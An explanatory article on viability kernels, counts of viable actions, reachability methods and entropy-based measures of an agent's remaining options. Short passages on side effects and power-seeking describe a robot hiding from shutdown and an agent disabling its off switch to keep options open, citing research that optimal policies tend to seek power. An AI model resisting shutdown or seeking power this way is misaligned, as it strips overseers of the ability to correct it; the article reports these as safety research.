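# Measuring an agent's safety by the options it has left

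## What it means to measure safety by remaining options

Researchers in several fields judge how safe an agent is by how much it can still do. An agent here is anything that chooses actions over time, such as a robot, control software, or a game-playing program. Its options can shrink long before anything goes wrong, so engineers and AI researchers have tried to quantify the options it has left.

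A delivery robot on a loading dock can roll one square north, south, east or west. All four moves are harmless in the middle of the dock, three are harmless on a square beside the ledge, and two are harmless where the dock narrows to a strip one square wide with a drop on either side. The robot has not fallen in any of these places, so a record of falls would not distinguish between them. But if a wheel slips and the robot moves in a random direction, it falls with probability zero in the middle of the dock, a quarter beside the ledge and a half on the strip. If the robot is rolling towards the edge too fast to stop, it still has not fallen, but it has no move left that prevents the fall.

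In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated version of this problem, a grid with a cliff between the start and the target. They gave the agent extra reward for keeping its choice of actions spread out. As they increased this reward, the agent walked further from the cliff, which gave it more room for error but made it take longer to reach the target.

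### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work shares one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the robot's square and speed. An action is a move it can make, such as rolling north. A transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. For example, rolling north on a wet floor might carry the robot two squares one time in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include everything about the agent's situation that affects what happens next. Two robots on the same square, one parked and one at full speed, have different futures, so speed has to be part of the state.

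A policy is a rule that picks a move in every state, such as "turn back if the next square is a drop, otherwise head for the charger". A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, such as 1 for a delivered parcel. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 times as much as one delivered now, because 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. An optimal policy collects the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving an agent's policy through trial, error and reward.

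The failure set contains the states that the designer says the agent must never enter. For the robot, these are all the squares below the dock. An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of a destroyed robot, which no later policy can repair. A robot that its owner has permanently switched off is also in an absorbing state, whether or not the designer includes that state in the failure set.

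### Three meanings of "recoverable"

People who call a situation recoverable may mean that failure is still avoidable, that the agent can get back to where it was, or that it can still achieve other goals. In practice, a situation can meet some of these conditions but not others.

A state is viable if, with the right actions, the agent can avoid failure forever. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *A Learnable Safety Measure* with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity pulls harder the lower it gets. The ship can use one of two levels of thrust or let itself fall. Of its five states, state 5 is the crash. In state 4, the ship is still in the air, but no sequence of thrusts can save it. In state 3, exactly one action keeps the ship up, and that action works indefinitely, but the ship cannot climb back to states 1 and 2.

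So state 3 is viable, but the step that led there was not reversible. An action is reversible if the agent can afterwards return to where it was. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its notion of safety entirely on being able to return. It compares this to a skier who stays out of a valley with no lift, where the skier could be in perfect health but unable to get back up.

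Sometimes an agent can return to an earlier state only by failing first, as when a walking robot topples and an operator stands it up again. Massiani and colleagues explicitly allow for cases in which the agent passes through the failure set and then returns to viable states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, rule out such recoveries for a rover that explores unknown terrain. Their rover may visit a place only if the place meets a safety threshold, the rover can reach it, and the rover can drive back through places that also meet the threshold.

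In the remaining sense, an agent's options are the goals it could still achieve. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot whose designers gave it a slightly wrong reward function. If the robot breaks an expensive machine before they notice and correct the error, the correction comes too late, because the right objective probably needed the machine. Even if the robot itself is undamaged, it has lost the ability to do well under a reward function that nobody had written down when the machine broke.

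A reversible action keeps other goals within reach, apart from the delay of going back, but an action can also keep them within reach without being reversible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that smashes a vase because the vase is on the shortest path with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo what it did, but the omelette required breaking the eggs, and doing so left nearly everything else in the kitchen as available as before.

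Viability doesn't guarantee that an agent can still reach its goals. A robot that drops into a harmless pit with no way out will never enter the failure set, but it will never deliver another parcel either. Being able to reach many goals also doesn't guarantee viability if future goals are discounted. With γ = 0.9, anything that happens a hundred steps from now has a weight of about 0.00003, so an agent certain to be destroyed at that point can score almost as high as one that will last forever. Here, an option is "recoverable" if failure is still avoidable after the agent takes it, and "reversible" if there must also be a way back.

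### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand is viability theory. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) dates it to 1976 and to an attempt to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a rule that allows many possible futures from one state, and necessity became a set of constraints that an acceptable future must never break. Viability theorists look for all the futures that satisfy these constraints, whereas an optimiser would look for the best one.

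*A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin (1982), contains an early form of the idea behind later measures of remaining options. The theory assigns to every state the set of controls that keep the system within its constraints. Aubin observed that a larger set makes the system's regulation more flexible and therefore more robust, and that states are more robust the further they lie from the boundary of the permitted region. He had economies in mind more than robots and conceded that the theory was not ready for engineers, but by 2011 it had been applied to aircraft landings and the steering of small submarines.

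Heim and Spröwitz (2018) applied this idea to legged robots in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*. To find out how forgiving a leg design is before anyone has written a controller for it, they measured how many combinations of state and action avoid a fall. A year later, Heim and colleagues defined the safety measure Λ for individual states as the quantity of viable actions available in each state.

Reinforcement learning came to the subject from a different problem, which was how to explore safely. A learning agent has to try things out, and the classical guarantees for exploration assume an ergodic environment, meaning that from any state, some policy leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as a world in which every mistake is eventually forgiven. Most physical systems are not ergodic. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot try again. Their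 remedy is to let the agent explore only under policies from which it could return home, with at least a chosen probability, if someone called it back at a random moment. They do not demand certainty, since some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break a machine. Deciding whether such a policy exists is still NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, so they enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check, and their agent explores less as a result.

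The third source is the worry that the objective itself is wrong. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited list of research problems, treat this separately from dangerous exploration. They call it the problem of negative side effects. If an agent's reward function covers moving a box but leaves out the vase in the way, the agent may knock the vase over even when it correctly predicts that it will. An agent that explores dangerously may instead have the right objective but not yet have learned that a wet mop does not belong in an electrical outlet.

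*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes the same distinction between a problem of learning and a problem of reward design. Some methods of safe exploration teach an agent to avoid getting trapped or damaged, because that would reduce its reward, but leave it free to damage its surroundings when the reward function doesn't penalize doing so. *Conservative Agency* argues that an agent trained by safe methods can still learn arbitrarily undesirable policies if its objective is misspecified. It proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue a collection of other goals.

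### The choices behind every measure

Measuring remaining options requires deciding what counts as an option, whose options to include and how to use the result.

An option might be an action available now, a state the agent could reach later, or a goal it could still achieve, and these definitions can give different counts. If the delivery robot gets a second button that also means "north", it has five actions but the same four destinations. A way out can also exist without the agent knowing how to use it. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that cannot tell which of two possible worlds it is in. Each world has a route home, but the routes differ, so the agent does not know which one to take. They conclude that going out is unsafe, even though an outside observer could point to the way back in both cases.

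Almost all the measures count the agent's own options, which is convenient because the designer already has a model of the agent's actions. But the people around the agent have options too. *Conservative Agency* raises the case of a robot that foresees its own shutdown and hides in the factory. Hiding preserves more of the robot's options than standing still would, but it prevents the designers from correcting the robot, which is the option that matters most to them. For this reason, attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses.

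A designer can use the measure of remaining options as a floor, forbidding every action that takes the agent below some minimum. This suits cases where the designer knows exactly what the agent has to avoid. In other cases it is too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that must always be able to restore its starting state can never make the omelette, however large the reward. They prefer to multiply the measure by an adjustable weight and subtract it from the reward as a penalty. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the benefit of saving a few steps, but the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

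The designer can also have the agent maximise the number of options it has. Amodei and colleagues report that researchers often do this with empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations or states. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and gains more by getting the key. With no other reward, agents that maximise empowerment learn to keep clear of walls and to pick up keys.

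### Safety in one literature, power in another

Amodei and colleagues suggest penalizing an agent's empowerment, to keep it out of positions from which it could easily do harm. For example, they would rather a cleaning robot never carried a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics, even if it had no intention of pouring the water out. They recognize that a crude penalty could backfire, since an agent might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Their suggestion still runs counter to Aubin's observation, because he treats a wide choice of controls as a sign of robustness, while they want the agent to be able to do less.

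Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the second view precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging how well the agent could do across many reward functions, a quantity they call POWER. They prove that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An agent can act this way without valuing power itself, because staying in operation is useful for nearly any other goal.

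The robot on the loading dock gains options when it backs away from the ledge, and it may also gain options when it disables its own off switch. A count of viable actions distinguishes the two cases only through the failure set. If the designer does not list "switched off" as a failure, a robot that is off can never fail, so the count gives it no reason to resist being switched off. An average over many goals does give it a reason, because a robot that is off cannot work towards any of them. A large number of options can therefore mean that an agent is out of danger or that it has become hard to stop, depending on which options are counted, who holds them, and how hard the agent is pushed to gain more.

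## The viability kernel and the volume of the viable set

An action can be harmless now and still make a later failure certain, so counting the safe actions in a state requires looking more than one step ahead. Viability theorists therefore work out for every state whether failure is still avoidable, which lets them count the actions that keep it avoidable.

### Computing the kernel

The calculation starts from the failure set, S_F. The viability kernel, S_V, is the largest set of states outside S_F in which every state has at least one action leading back into the set. An agent inside the kernel can avoid failure forever by always taking such an action. An agent outside it will fail within a finite time whatever it does, which is why *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the kernel as the largest safe set.

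The viable set Q_V contains the pairs of states and actions that keep the agent inside the kernel:

Q_V = {(s, a) : T(s, a) is in S_V}

Here T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The definition assumes that each action has exactly one outcome.

If the system has finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel. Start with all the states outside the failure set and call them K_0. Delete every state that has no action leading into K_0, and call what remains K_1. Some of the remaining states may have relied on the deleted ones, so the deletion has to be repeated:

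K_(n+1) = {s in K_n : T(s, a) is in K_n for some action a}

The procedure stops at the first round that deletes no states, and the remaining states are the kernel. K_n, the set left after n rounds, contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure for the next n steps. If a state is deleted in round 5, even the best policy starting there fails on the fifth step.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving straight at the ledge of its dock and cannot reverse. Its state consists of the number of free squares ahead, from 0 to 3, and its speed, from 0 to 3 squares per step, which gives 16 states. At each step it slows down by one, keeps its speed or speeds up by one, and then rolls forward by its new speed. Round 1 deletes the three states in which the robot goes over the ledge even if it brakes: speed 2 or 3 with no squares left, and speed 3 with one square left. Round 2 deletes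 speed 3 with two squares left, because braking to speed 2 uses up both squares and puts the robot at the ledge at speed 2, a state that round 1 deleted. Round 3 deletes nothing, so the kernel has 12 states.

Engineers often run the same procedure on numbers instead of sets, in a field called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They give every state a margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the failure set. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will pass through if it acts as well as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation that this value satisfies:

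V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(T(s, a))}

States with a negative value are doomed, and the rest make up the kernel. Unlike the kernel alone, the value also shows how close the best path comes to failure.

### Counting viable actions

Heim and colleagues define the safety measure Λ(s) as the size of the slice of Q_V at state s. If there are finitely many actions, Λ(s) is the number of viable ones. If the actions form a continuous range, such as all thrusts between zero and full power, Λ(s) is the length, area or volume of the viable part of that range, so its value depends on the units of the actions.

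In the hovering spaceship example, the failure set is {5}. The first round of deletion removes state 4, where the ship is doomed but has not yet crashed, and leaves the kernel {1, 2, 3}. Only one of the three actions in state 3 is viable, so Λ(3) = 1. States 1 and 3 are both viable because a pilot in either can fly forever, but a single wrong choice in state 3 makes a crash unavoidable.

The robot on the dock has these values of Λ:

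| Speed | 0 free squares | 1 free square | 2 free squares | 3 free squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 (doomed) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 (doomed) | 0 (doomed) | 0 (doomed) | 1 |

Λ mostly falls as the robot gets faster or closer to the ledge, as a safety measure should. But with three free squares, Λ is higher at speed 1 than when the robot is parked, even though the parked robot is in no more danger. The parked robot has only two actions to choose from because it cannot slow down. So Λ depends on the available actions as well as the danger, and states are easiest to compare when they all offer the same actions.

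The count describes the system and does not depend on which policy the agent follows. Heim's doctoral thesis, *Viability in State-Action Space* (2020), presents this as an advantage, since the resulting measure of robustness holds for every policy that avoids failure. But Λ(s) covers only the next action. A state with three viable actions gets the same count whether those actions lead to open space or to a dead end. The long-run alternative is to measure the entropy of the agent's future actions.

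Heim and colleagues judge an action by the state it leads to. Their Q-safety measure, Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(T(s, a)), is the number of viable actions the agent will have after taking action a in state s. An action is viable exactly when Λ_Q is above zero, so Λ_Q determines the whole viable set and therefore Λ.

### Avoiding failure and reaching a target

Viability differs from back-reachability, which depends on a target the designer chooses. The back-reachable set contains the states from which the agent can reach that target in a finite time. If the target is state 1 of the spaceship, then state 3 is viable but not back-reachable, because the ship cannot climb back up. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that can stay on its feet indefinitely without ever getting past the obstacles between it and its destination.

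A state can also be back-reachable without being viable. If the target is "be on the last square before the ledge", the robot on the dock can reach it from a state with two free squares and speed 3, but it will be going too fast to stop there. That starting state is therefore in the back-reachable set but not in the viability kernel.

The two sets often coincide. Heim and colleagues note that they do when the kernel is ergodic, meaning that the agent can travel between any two viable states. Some methods rely on a similar condition. In *VBOC*, La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023) compute kernels for robot arms by assuming that a state is viable if and only if the arm can reach an equilibrium, a state in which it can stay put. They argue that this holds for most robot arms. It would not hold for an aeroplane that can avoid failure forever by circling but can never stop in the air.

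Engineers call the set of states from which the agent cannot avoid failure the backward reachable set of the failure set. The viability kernel is the complement of this set, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes. The terminology is confusing because "reachable" usually means that some choice of actions leads to a target, but here it means that every choice leads to failure.

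Many of these calculations also stop at a fixed horizon, which corresponds to ending the deletion after n rounds. The result then includes states from which the agent can avoid failure for n steps but must fail later. Many engineers also allow for disturbances such as wind and count a state as safe only if the agent can avoid failure under the worst disturbance, which shrinks the safe set.

### Can an agent keep its options above a minimum?

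A state with only one viable action is viable but risky if the motors sometimes misfire, so Heim and colleagues define safe level sets. S_λ contains the states with Λ(s) > λ, and Q_λ contains the state-action pairs that lead into S_λ. They claim that an agent choosing from Q_λ arrives in a state with at least one action that keeps it in S_λ, so it can maintain a minimum level of λ "indefinitely".

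This is true for λ = 0, where it only restates the definition of the kernel, but it is false in general. Suppose state s1 has three viable actions, all leading to s2, where the only viable action is to stay. Then Λ(s1) = 3 and Λ(s2) = 1. An action that leads from another state, s0, into s1 belongs to Q_2, because s1 has more than two viable actions. But once the agent is in s1, it has to move to s2 or fail, so it cannot keep to level 2 for even one more step.

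The argument fails because Λ(s1) counts the actions that lead into the kernel, but to hold the level, the agent needs an action that leads into S_2. Three actions that lead into the kernel may include none that leads into S_2. On the dock, for example, the only state with Λ = 3 is speed 1 with three free squares, and each of its three actions leads to a state where Λ is 2 or 1.

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) state that an agent can stay within a set of state-action pairs forever only if every pair in the set leads to a state that itself has a pair in the set. They call such a set a control constraint and point out that Q_V is the largest one, but that not every subset of Q_V qualifies. In the counterexample, Q_2 doesn't qualify because it contains the move from s0 to s1 but no pair that starts in s1.

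Treating states with a low Λ as failures and computing the kernel again fixes this problem. For a chosen level λ, the procedure starts with the states where Λ(s) > λ and repeatedly deletes every state with no action leading into the remaining set, until nothing changes. In every remaining state, the agent has more than λ viable actions, and at least one of them leads to another such state. In the counterexample at level 2, s2 is excluded from the start and s1 is deleted in the first round. On the dock, no states survive at level 2 either. At level 1, seven states survive, and the robot can keep at least two viable actions forever by parking with at least one square to spare.

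Even in the repaired set, the agent is guaranteed to hold the level only if it chooses carefully. A designer who expects slips might want more than λ actions that each preserve the level. This requires a stricter deletion rule, which removes every state with λ or fewer actions leading into the remaining set. On the dock, this rule deletes every state, even at level 1. A parked robot can only stay parked or roll forward, and each roll brings it closer to the ledge until it has a single safe action left.

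### Learning the measure by trial

The deletion procedure needs the transition rule, which engineers often don't have for a real robot. Heim and colleagues wanted to learn Λ_Q from trials alone. After each action, their agent observes only the next state and whether it has failed. If it has failed, it records 0 for that action. Otherwise it records its current estimate of Λ for the new state.

They prove that in a finite system, with unlimited random trials, the estimates for all unviable actions converge to 0. The estimates become correct first in states where every action leads directly to failure, then in states one step further back, and so on. The deletion procedure removes states in the same order, so the agent is in effect carrying out that procedure through experience.

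The estimates have to start too high, though. If they start too low, the agent may write off a viable action by mistake. But an agent with high initial estimates will try many fatal actions. To get around this, Heim and colleagues model Λ_Q with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every point and usually assumes that nearby points have similar values. From this one model they derive two sets of state-action pairs:

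- The optimistic set contains the pairs for which the probability that Λ_Q > 0 exceeds a modest threshold. The agent uses this set to estimate Λ.
- The cautious set contains the pairs for which the probability that Λ_Q exceeds a chosen safety level is above a stricter threshold. The agent picks its actions from this set.

Within the cautious set, the agent tries the action whose value is most uncertain, because it will learn the most from that action. If no action in the current state qualifies, the agent takes the one most likely to qualify. The algorithm can therefore still choose an action when the agent cannot maintain the chosen level, so the false claim about level sets does not break the algorithm.

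They tested this in two simulations. One was a continuous version of the spaceship, which could change its thrust only once per second. The delay enlarged the region in which the ship was doomed but had not yet crashed. They deliberately gave the model a bad starting guess, in which most of the initial optimistic set lay outside the true viable set. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the true set, and 8% of the samples had ended in failure.

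The other simulation was a standard simplified model of running, with an 80 kg point mass on a springy, weightless leg one metre long. Once per stride, at the top of the flight phase, the agent chose the leg's landing angle. Falling over or reversing direction counted as failure. To imitate an engineer with an imperfect model, the researchers set some of the statistical model's parameters using a simulated runner whose spring was 20% too soft. After 500 samples, the agent had learned a conservative set that covered nearly all of the true set, again with a failure rate of 8%.

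In the running model, Λ shrinks gradually along most of the boundary, so the agent could infer where the boundary was with few or no falls. Along one edge, Λ drops abruptly because the states beyond it are physically impossible, such as starting underground. This breaks the smoothness assumption, and the agent had to fail repeatedly to find that edge. So an agent can use a count of actions to detect a boundary before reaching it, provided the count shrinks gradually.

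Both problems have one state variable and one action variable. The researchers could compute the right answer by brute force, which made it easy to choose good settings for the statistical model. A failure rate of 8% is also far too high for a machine that a single fall would destroy. Heim and colleagues recommend the method only where failures are "costly but not critical", as with small legged robots.

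An agent can also learn to be safe without learning the count. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe used the same learning algorithm on the spaceship, but let the agent follow an ordinary controller and override it only when necessary. The agent failed four times in 196 samples, though this rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8% because its starting guess was conservative. The final policy was safe in nearly the whole kernel and differed from the best safe policy by only 2% of the action range on average. The learned set was 43% smaller than the true viable set, because the agent had learned the boundary only where its controller was likely to cross it. That is enough to avoid crashes, but a Λ calculated from such a set would be much too low.

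In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a large enough finite penalty for failure to an ordinary reward function makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can. Any larger penalty also works in theory, although the smallest sufficient one is often impossible to compute. A designer can therefore pursue safety without the kernel, but still needs it to measure how many options remain.

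### Why large systems are hard

The standard way to compute a kernel for a continuous system is to lay a grid over the states and run the deletion procedure on the grid points. With n points for each of d state variables, the grid has n^d points. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, a name that *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) traces to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1961. At ten points per variable, the grid for a drone with 13 state variables has 10^13 points, which take up 80 terabytes at eight bytes each. Calculating Λ requires a grid over the actions as well, so a simulated walker with 17 state variables and six action variables has 10^23 state-action pairs at the same resolution.

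A kernel computed on a finite grid can also include states that are in fact doomed. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* points out that this happens because the guarantees hold only in the limit as the grid becomes infinitely fine. The method it proposes overestimates the doomed region at any resolution, so it errs on the side of caution.

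One way to reduce the computation is to look only for the kernel's boundary. In 2023, La Rocca and colleagues computed states exactly on the boundary and trained a neural network on them. They tested this on pendulums with one, two and three links, which have two, four and six state variables. On the three-link pendulum, their method took less than half an hour to reach the accuracy that a competing learning method reached in six hours. The computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

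### What recent methods achieve

For small systems, the safe set can now be computed while the robot is moving. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a grid solver for graphics processors that handles a standard pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds. Engineers used to compute such sets in advance, over minutes or hours, and look up the stored result, which was out of date as soon as the wind or terrain changed. With four variables, the solver takes 16 milliseconds at 31 grid points per variable but 220 at 51 points, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times per second. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for systems with more than four.

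Those other methods mostly replace the grid with a neural network that estimates V(s). The best known, DeepReach, trains the network to satisfy the governing equation at randomly sampled states. *ConDR* (2026) explains that a training error that overestimates the value can make a doomed state look safe, while one that underestimates it only makes the agent overcautious.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) handled systems with up to 80 state variables by training backwards from the end of a fixed horizon, one time interval at a time. Their false-positive rate in the 80-variable test was about 2%. The exact solution for that test system is known because the system breaks down into simpler parts, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method works on systems whose parts are tightly coupled.

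Their test with a 13-variable drone flying through a gate is harder. The network labelled 3.73% of the state space as safe. The researchers then used a statistical check to certify a region covering 3.65% of the space, with near-total confidence that at most 1% of starting states in it lead to failure. Neither of the two earlier methods they tried produced a region that passed this check. The percentages are small mainly because, from most random starting states, gravity soon pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit whatever it does.

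Feng and colleagues also trained a network to protect a simulated racing car from a badly tuned controller, using an overhead image of the track as input. The protected car had no collisions in 50 trials, even on new tracks, while the unprotected controller crashed in about half. A real model car completed ten laps without a collision when protected, but hit something three times in its first lap when unprotected. An approximate safe set can therefore be useful in practice, although all of these sets cover a finite horizon and are not strictly kernels.

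Certificates like the one for the drone tend to exclude many safe states. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) compute a cautious certified region in advance and then, while the system is running, recheck the states near the current one to recover some of the safe states left out. In simulated drone races, this let more drones reach their goals safely.

A method can score well by volume and still get the boundary of the safe set badly wrong. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a system with 40 state variables. An older method, MPC-DeepReach, had the best scores by volume. Its predicted safe set overlapped 98% with the states its controller actually kept safe, and only 0.25% of the states it classified as safe led to failure. The paper also compared the predicted boundaries with the exact solution on 100 two-dimensional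 slices through the state space. MPC-DeepReach produced the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices, and on nine it produced no boundary at all. The paper's new method got the number of curves wrong on 27 slices, although 3% of the states it classified as safe led to failure. The slices take up a negligible share of a 40-dimensional space, so errors on them barely affect the volume scores.

This matters for Λ because Λ is the size of the viable set's slice at the agent's current state. A network could estimate the volume of the whole viable set almost perfectly and still miscount the actions available in that state.

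In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) came closer to learning such slices in a large system, the walker with 17 state variables and six action variables. They cannot guarantee safety forever because they allow for unlimited random noise. They therefore call a state viable if some policy avoids failure with high probability over a fixed horizon. Their agent learns a model of its own dynamics from an initial dataset, then uses that model to train a safety filter to avoid both failures and unfamiliar situations. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and replaces any action on the wrong side with the nearest permitted one.

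The agent failed at least a hundred times less often during training than agents trained with the established methods that Eisele and colleagues used for comparison. Training also rewards the filter for permitting as many actions as it safely can. The share of actions it permits is still only a rough counterpart of Λ, because the true set of viable actions need not have a flat edge and the filter also forbids actions that are merely unfamiliar. As the agent gathers data, more of its surroundings become familiar and the filter should loosen. For the walker, this expansion was limited and performance stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues see as a weakness of their method in systems with many variables.

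## Counting options over time: entropy, path occupancy and empowerment

Λ counts only the viable actions an agent has now, but other measures cover a longer period. Discounted entropy and the maximum occupancy principle add up how varied the agent's behaviour can be over its whole future. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes the agent could bring about within a fixed number of steps.

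### Entropy and viable actions

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices there. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the entropy is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

An agent that always picks the same action has an entropy of zero. An agent that picks evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An agent that picks one of the four 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.17.

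In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues connect entropy to Λ. A safe policy never takes an unviable action, so in state s it can spread its choices over at most Λ(s) actions. Entropy over k actions is highest when all k are equally likely, and it then equals ln k. Every safe policy therefore satisfies

H(π(·|s)) ≤ ln Λ(s)

To look beyond the present state, they add up the entropy along the agent's path and discount it like a reward:

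S(s, π) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t H(π(·|s_t)), starting from s_0 = s

The bound applies at every step, so a safe agent can only collect a lot of entropy by staying in states where Λ is high. Suppose an agent has three viable actions, but all of them lead to a state where it can only wait. It can collect at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has two viable actions at every step can collect ln 2 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.93. Discounted entropy therefore ranks the second agent's starting state higher, even though Λ is higher in the first agent's.

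A designer could instead add up ln Λ(s) along the path. Massiani and colleagues reject this because it gives the agent credit for viable actions it never takes. For example, state A might have three viable actions, where one stays in A and the other two lead to a state where the agent can only wait. An agent that always stays in A would collect ln 3 at every step, for a total of 10.99, even though one mistaken action would trap it in the waiting state. The agent that always has two viable actions would total only 6.93. Discounted entropy reverses the ranking, because the agent in A can only collect entropy by sometimes taking the actions that lead to the waiting state. Its best policy is to stay in A about 80% of the time, for a total of only 2.28.

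A low S doesn't imply that options are scarce, though. A robot that stays parked in the middle of the loading dock has zero entropy but is in no danger. Only the highest S that a safe policy could achieve is informative about the state itself.

### Entropy, reward and penalties

Massiani and colleagues look for the safe policy that maximises

expected discounted reward + α · S(s, π)

The temperature α sets how much reward the agent will give up for more entropy. They prove that S never falls as α rises, and the argument is short. Let G_1 and S_1 be the reward and entropy of the best policy at temperature α_1, and let G_2 and S_2 be those of the best policy at a higher temperature α_2. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

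G_1 + α_1 S_1 ≥ G_2 + α_1 S_2

G_2 + α_2 S_2 ≥ G_1 + α_2 S_1

Adding the two lines gives (α_2 − α_1)(S_2 − S_1) ≥ 0, so S_2 is at least as large as S_1. The first line then implies that G_2 is at most G_1, so a higher temperature never increases reward. As α grows without limit, the best policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses only among safe policies, but an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know in advance which policies are safe. The usual substitute is to allow every policy and subtract a penalty p for failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough finite penalty gives the same result as the constraint when there is no entropy term. No finite penalty is enough once the entropy term is added, because the optimal policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to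 exp(q/α), where q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. This probability is never zero, however bad the action, so the agent always has some chance of stepping off the cliff.

An action is fatal if it takes the agent out of the viability kernel. Their theorem for this case guarantees that, for any small numbers δ and ε, there is a finite penalty above which the agent takes each fatal action with probability at most δ and each viable action with probability within ε of the constrained optimum. In their proof, the penalty that guarantees δ grows linearly with α, and each tenfold cut in δ adds the same amount to it. The penalty may also have to grow exponentially with the delay between the fatal action and the failure, to make up for discounting.

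Even when δ is small, an agent that runs for long enough can become likely to take a fatal action. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal action at each step, an agent has a 63% chance of taking one within 1,000 steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore test a controller that always takes the policy's most likely action. If there are n actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so it cannot be fatal once δ is below 1/n. Once the penalty exceeds some finite value, this action is also the constrained policy's most likely one, apart from ties. The controller always makes the same choice in the same state, so its own entropy is zero, and S describes the policy it was derived from.

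These proofs cover systems with finitely many states and actions, in which every action has exactly one outcome. They do not show that the controller withstands noise. Massiani and colleagues argue informally that a random disturbance is less likely to push the agent into an unviable state if the agent keeps away from states with few viable actions. They leave a precise version of this argument to future work and rely on experiments.

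### The cliff, the pendulum and the hopper

In their cliff grid, the agent can move in four directions and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the target column. In one version, a fence removes the moves that lead over the edge, so an agent beside the cliff has three actions and its entropy there is at most ln 3. This makes those squares less attractive, which gives an agent one square further out a reason to avoid one of its moves and so lowers its entropy too. The effect spreads outwards and weakens with distance.

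When the agent maximised entropy alone, without the reward, it headed for the target if it started on the right and for the top left corner if it started on the left. All four actions remain available at the target. In a corner, two of the four moves bump into a wall and leave the agent where it was, but they count towards the entropy like any other action.

In the other version, the agent could fall off the cliff and received a penalty if it did. It then stayed at the bottom permanently, where it still had four actions, though none had any effect. Its total discounted entropy there could still reach ln 4 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 27.7 before multiplying by α, as much as at the target. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature therefore made the agent less safe, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature.

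Reward and safety conflicted more directly in the pendulum experiment. The pendulum started upright, failed if it leaned more than 90 degrees, and got the most reward for leaning at 40 degrees. At that angle, its motor was too weak to stop it from falling further. Agents trained at low temperatures leaned as far towards 40 degrees as they could without falling. Agents trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright, where they earned less reward but had more room for error.

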